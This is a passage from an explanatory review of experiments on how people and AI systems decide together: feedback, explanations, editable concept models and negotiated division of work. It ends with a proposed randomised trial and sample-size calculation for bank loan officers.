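These averages are of little use for predicting results at any particular bank. In the published version of the 2024 analysis, 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, and the 2026 figure is 93.8%. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, compared with both the person alone and whichever of the two did better alone. Gains over the person alone were larger in experiments that included explanations. Crowdworkers, who take part in many of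 these experiments, benefited less from AI than other people did. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all of these patterns as hypotheses, since experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

An officer can learn when to trust the system only if she finds out how its recommendations turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 publications behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave people feedback on the right answers in any condition. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice.

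| Design | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The contrast is more striking in the lower half of the table, where explanations were associated with clearly negative synergy without feedback and better results with it. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This makes sense if people find explanations convincing and need to see outcomes to learn which ones to trust.

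This isn't yet evidence that feedback causes better joint decisions, because participants weren't randomly assigned to receive feedback or not in any of the 74 publications. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks with quick, clear answers, where people can judge the AI more easily anyway. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of 12 other study features added in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But the figure for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results from at most 10 publications, and its interval includes zero.

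A recent experiment suggests that the combination isn't enough. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. For each of 20 decisions, everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o and learned the right answer afterward. Three quarters also read a prose explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

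The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (*p* = 0.44). People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, but the increase was at least as large when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. Around 30% of people beat the AI's accuracy with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with around 23% with a persuasive one, though this difference could be due to chance. Everybody received feedback, so the experiment can't show what feedback adds, but it does show that people given both fluent explanations and feedback can still be no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

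Officers would wait years for the outcomes of new loans, so the bank could have them practise with the shared page on old applications and immediately show them whether each business repaid.

### Evidence that people can read but not change

Two direct tests of Miller's proposal to show evidence for and against each option, instead of a recommendation, have had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the weight of evidence for and against each of the three price levels, without a prediction.

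The researchers scored people's stated probabilities by their average squared error, known as the Brier score. Someone who gives a loan an 80% chance of repayment scores 0.04 if it is repaid and 0.64 if it isn't, so lower is better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
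| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer. They avoided many of the AI's errors without rejecting much more of its good advice.

The gain is smaller than it sounds. Anyone who gave every answer they chose a 50% probability would have scored 0.25, better than the average in all three groups. People did so badly partly because Le and colleagues picked houses on which the AI was wrong half of the time. That choice also favours any display that makes people follow the AI less. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price, the rates in the table imply that the full display would produce fewer correct answers than the prediction alone if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time.

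Nobody judged the houses without AI, so the trial can't show that the display was better than no help. All participants also saw the same 12 houses. In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices. The correct price for one house was high, but misleading evidence pointed to medium, and everyone with the full display chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a trial with more of the comparisons a bank would want. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. They could win up to £6 for accuracy. The AI alone scored 0.178.

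| Help | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.154), but all the groups with evidence took significantly longer than people given a recommendation or no help. The group that got evidence on request came closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average accuracy. In that group, 63% of people opened both sides of the evidence for every individual.

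Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were very noisy. If evidence on request had improved on the plain recommendation by as much as the full display did in the house-price trial, this experiment would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, although average scores were worse with evidence on request than with the plain recommendation.

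The AI was probably also too weak to help much, since it was only slightly better than people alone. But Kornowicz found that the AI changed how people thought. When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three of the individual's characteristics on average, and those with AI mentioned two or fewer. Those with AI may have left some of the thinking to the system, even when it gave them only evidence.

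Experts working with a stronger AI benefit more clearly, but again show little synergy. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), doctors diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders with help from PULSE, a system that proposes several diagnoses, looks up medical papers on them and revises its list. Some doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing PULSE's answer, and others saw it from the start.

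| Who made the diagnosis | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57% |
| One senior specialist alone | 66% |
| Five junior specialists alone | 35% on average |
| The same five after reading PULSE's answer | 48–56% |
| Three other junior specialists, with PULSE from the start | 45–60% |
| Five residents (doctors in training) alone | 23% on average |
| Three other residents, with PULSE from the start | 49–62% |

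All five junior specialists improved, correcting between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, but none did as well as PULSE. PULSE got 47 of the 82 cases right, and the best of the five got 46. Among the doctors who had PULSE's answer from the start, the best resident got 51, and at least one specialist also beat PULSE. The resident's four-case lead over PULSE could easily be luck.

The two groups of doctors also used the advice differently. Those who diagnosed first ended up right and wrong on mostly the same cases as PULSE. The others differed from it more often, sometimes being right where it was wrong and sometimes the reverse. These results don't establish that AI advice should come first, which would contradict the usual recommendation, because Huang and colleagues compared different doctors in very small groups and didn't assign them at random. The doctors who diagnosed first had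 also considered each case twice.

### Representations that people can change

None of the people in these trials could correct the evidence and get a new answer from the AI. Concept bottleneck models allow this. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested these models with people on two tasks.

In the first task, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology examined ten photographs apiece, each showing a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model scored each photograph on clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" and predicted whether the growth was malignant. Participants could change any concept's score with a slider, and the model would then recalculate its prediction. Seven of the 12 made 93 edits in total, 14 of which changed the prediction.

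The model alone correctly diagnosed about 70% of the photographs, and participants using it correctly diagnosed about 78%. Those who made edits did about as well as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). No participant diagnosed without the model, so the 78% may reflect what dermatologists can do by themselves.

In the second task, 104 people, mostly students and university staff, played Blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and recommended a move. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide. Half of the participants had an accurate model and the rest had a weaker one.

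| Form of help | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 85% | 78% |
| Concepts that people could read | 91% | 81% |
| Concepts that people could edit, but didn't | 87% | 76% |
| Concepts that people edited | 84% | 84% |
| Model alone, on test hands | 99% | 81% |

(The table leaves out people who also saw a map of the parts of the image that influenced the model.) Being able to read the concepts raised accuracy over the recommendation alone, but the gain was barely significant (*p* = 0.042, one-sided test). Editing brought no significant gain. With the weaker model, people who made edits did better than those who could have but didn't. However, they chose whether to edit, so they may have been more careful players to begin with.

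With the accurate model, every group did worse than the model alone. People who knew another strategy may have trusted that strategy more than the recommendation. They also had almost nothing to correct, because the model hardly ever misread a card.

Furby and colleagues found another reason why editing helped so little. The dermatologists' edits mostly made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's verdicts didn't improve, apparently because it weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. The same could happen on the loan page. If the officer corrects the entry for late payments but the factor attached to it is wrong, the recommendation can still get worse, so she needs to be able to change the factors as well as the entries.

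Editing was more successful where it determined who did the work. In *Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 40 students and an AI labelled distorted pictures of objects and animals, such as dogs, vans and bottles. The students and the AI each described which pictures the person should handle, using seven conditions such as "blurred" or "rotated". The software recorded these descriptions as entries listing who does the task, under which conditions, and how accurately, then merged the two sides' descriptions.

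In the loan case, suppose the officer thinks she should handle seasonal applicants that depend on one customer, while the system's record suggests she should handle seasonal applicants that are new. One merging rule keeps only the conditions that both sides name, so all seasonal businesses go to her. The other combines all the conditions, so only new seasonal businesses with one main customer would go to her. But the prototype gave the person priority by restoring their original list whenever the combined list matched neither side's. Under this second rule, the AI could therefore only add conditions to the person's description, not remove them. The first rule led to more consistent assignments, which were also closer to the best possible ones when the AI could name several conditions at once.

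The students worked in three phases on different days:

1. They labelled 120 pictures alone and then saw the right answers. The AI labelled the same pictures, which showed both sides where each was weak.
2. They labelled 180 more with the AI's labels in view. After the first 30, a warning marked pictures that fitted their own description of what they should handle.
3. They did the same with another 180, using the merged description. Both sides could revise it after every 30 pictures.

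For the last 30 pictures of the second and third phases, the person labelled only the pictures that fitted the description and the AI labelled the rest.

People were more accurate with the merged description than with their own (*p* < 0.05). They were also more accurate than when they saw only the AI's labels, even in the final 30 pictures, where they did only part of the work (*p* < 0.001). They needed about 25% less time per picture with the merged description than with the AI's labels alone, including the time for negotiation. On the distortion the AI handled worst, seeing its labels had made people less accurate than they were alone, and the merged description recovered most of the lost accuracy.

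This is the most favourable result for a negotiated representation, and it fits the pattern that pairs do better when they divide the work. But all the students went through the phases in the same order, so by the third phase they had already labelled 300 distorted pictures. He et al. ran a pilot study that suggested practice didn't matter, but having half of the students use the merged description first would have settled the question.

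The merged description also included the AI's record of its own mistakes, which the students' own descriptions lacked. Simply showing the students that record might have worked as well. The "negotiation" was a fixed rule for merging two lists, and neither side gave reasons. A bank could still copy the idea by recording on the page which types of applicant each side judges well, provided it has enough past outcomes to know.

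*Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (Li and Jiang, 2026) tested a format closer to the loan page. Thirty educators planned school projects on a graph of goals, activities and assessments. Both the teacher and the AI could add or change items, and the AI read the whole graph before making suggestions. Each teacher also used an ordinary chat with a separate document, and half of them used the chat first. They rated the graph better for expressing their ideas. However, the study measured the teachers' experience and behaviour, not the quality of their plans, and people's preferences were a poor guide to accuracy in several of the experiments on review.

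### How few trials test all three conditions

A shared representation has to be readable by both sides, open to changes from both, and binding on the decision. The table sorts the trials by the last two conditions. It includes the graduate admissions experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which the AI revised its figures in response to arguments.

| Trial | What people could do | What changed as a result | Effect on accuracy |
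|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (Le and colleagues) | Read | Nothing | Better scores than with a prediction; no comparison with people alone |
| Incomes (Kornowicz) | Read | Nothing | No significant difference |
| Prose explanations (Marusich and colleagues) | Read | Nothing | No significant difference |
| Hormone disorders (Huang and colleagues) | Read | Nothing | Better than junior doctors alone; mostly no better than the AI |
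| Graduate admissions (Ma and colleagues) | Argue, and change their own figures | The AI's figures | Better than an explained recommendation, not clearly better than people alone |
| Skin and Blackjack (Furby and colleagues) | Change concept scores | The AI's verdict, after 12–15% of edits | No significant gain from editing |
| Distorted pictures (He and colleagues) | Change the description of who does what | Who labelled each picture | Better than with the person's own description |
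| Project plans (Li and Jiang) | Change the graph | The AI's later suggestions | Not measured |

The "read" rows would also include the experiments with argument graphs and with six layouts for an AI's reasoning, and the teaching experiment, in which people saw only the examples a teacher chose for them.

Among the trials that measured accuracy, only the concept-score trial and the distorted-picture trial come close to meeting all three conditions. In the concept trial, the AI filled in the scores and the person corrected them, but the AI couldn't reply to a correction. In the picture trial, both sides contributed to the description, but the description determined only how they divided the work, not how the AI judged a picture.

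Most of these trials also did not isolate the effect of letting people edit the representation. That requires giving one group an editable representation and another group the same representation without the editing. The Blackjack experiment did this, but with about 13 people in each group it could detect only very large effects, so the effect of editing is still almost untested.

### A trial that would isolate the effect

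A bank could run a better trial using old loans whose outcomes it knows. Each officer would receive the file as it stood at the time, plus something that isn't in the file, such as a recorded call in which the owner mentions a contract. Without such private knowledge, the trial would leave out the main reason for involving the officer. The trial should use the bank's usual mix of easy and hard cases, so that the AI is right as often as it normally is.

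The bank would assign officers at random to four groups and add figures for the AI alone:

| Group | What the officer has | What a comparison with the shared page shows |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | File and call | Whether working with the AI helps at all |
| Chat | The AI's recommendation and reasons in ordinary text; the AI revises them if she tells it something new | Whether the page is better than conversation |
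| Fixed page | The page with the AI's entries and result, which she can't change | Whether the ability to make changes matters |
| Shared page | The same page, with entries that both can change and a result that a program recomputes | – |
| AI alone, file only | No officer | Whether there is synergy |
| AI alone, file and call | No officer | Whether the officer adds judgement or only information |

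The comparison uses the chat instead of the plain recommendation because the chat is what the bank would otherwise use. If the chat did as well as the shared page, the bank would not need to build the page. The last row matters because an officer might improve the result just by passing on what the owner told her. If the AI does equally well with a transcript of the call, the bank should collect transcripts.

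All the groups with AI should use the same model and start from the same facts, reasons and probabilities. Before the trial, the bank should run the editing test on the shared page, because if the AI ignores the page, the bank will learn nothing about pages that work. Officers should practise on a few loans first, so that the trial doesn't just measure how unfamiliar the page is.

The main outcome would be the Brier score for the final estimate of repayment. The bank should also record wrong approvals and wrong refusals, how often officers follow the AI when it is wrong and reject it when it is right, and the time per loan. It should name one main comparison in advance, here the shared page against the chat, because someone who tests every pair of groups will probably find a difference by chance.

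The number of officers depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting, *d*, and the standard deviation of officers' scores, *SD*. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × *SD*² ÷ *d*²

The house-price trial had a standard deviation of about 0.067 with 12 cases per person, and a difference of 0.023 between its full display and the prediction. Using 0.067 and a slightly smaller difference of 0.02, the formula gives

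*n* = 2 × 10.5 × 0.0045 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 236 officers per group

The four groups together would need 944 officers, more than twice as many people as in any of the trials in the table. If each officer judged only four loans, as in the income trial, the standard deviation might be nearer 0.098, and each group would need about 505 officers. If the bank cared only about improvements of 0.04 or more, 59 officers per group would be enough, with 12 loans each.

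The formula treats the loans as fixed. If every officer judged the same 12, the result might depend on a few odd cases, as with the house that misled everyone. Drawing each officer's 12 at random from a pool of a few hundred would be better, though this adds some noise and so requires somewhat more officers.

Few banks could spare 944 officers. For the main comparison, each officer could instead judge 12 loans with the chat and 12 different ones with the shared page, with half of the officers starting with each. If officers' scores with the chat and the page had a correlation of 0.5, about 118 officers would be enough, compared with 472 split between two separate groups. But officers who use the page first may keep listing and weighing factors when they switch to the chat. The bank can check for this by separately analyzing each officer's first 12 loans, which are judged before anyone switches.

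The same trial could test whether feedback matters by telling a random half of the officers, after each practice loan, whether the business repaid. The bank would need no extra officers to learn whether feedback helps on average. To learn whether feedback helps more with the shared page than with the chat, the bank would need about four times as many officers to detect a difference of the same size. This is because each of the four combinations has only half as many officers as the shared-page or chat group, and the estimate combines the noise from all four.
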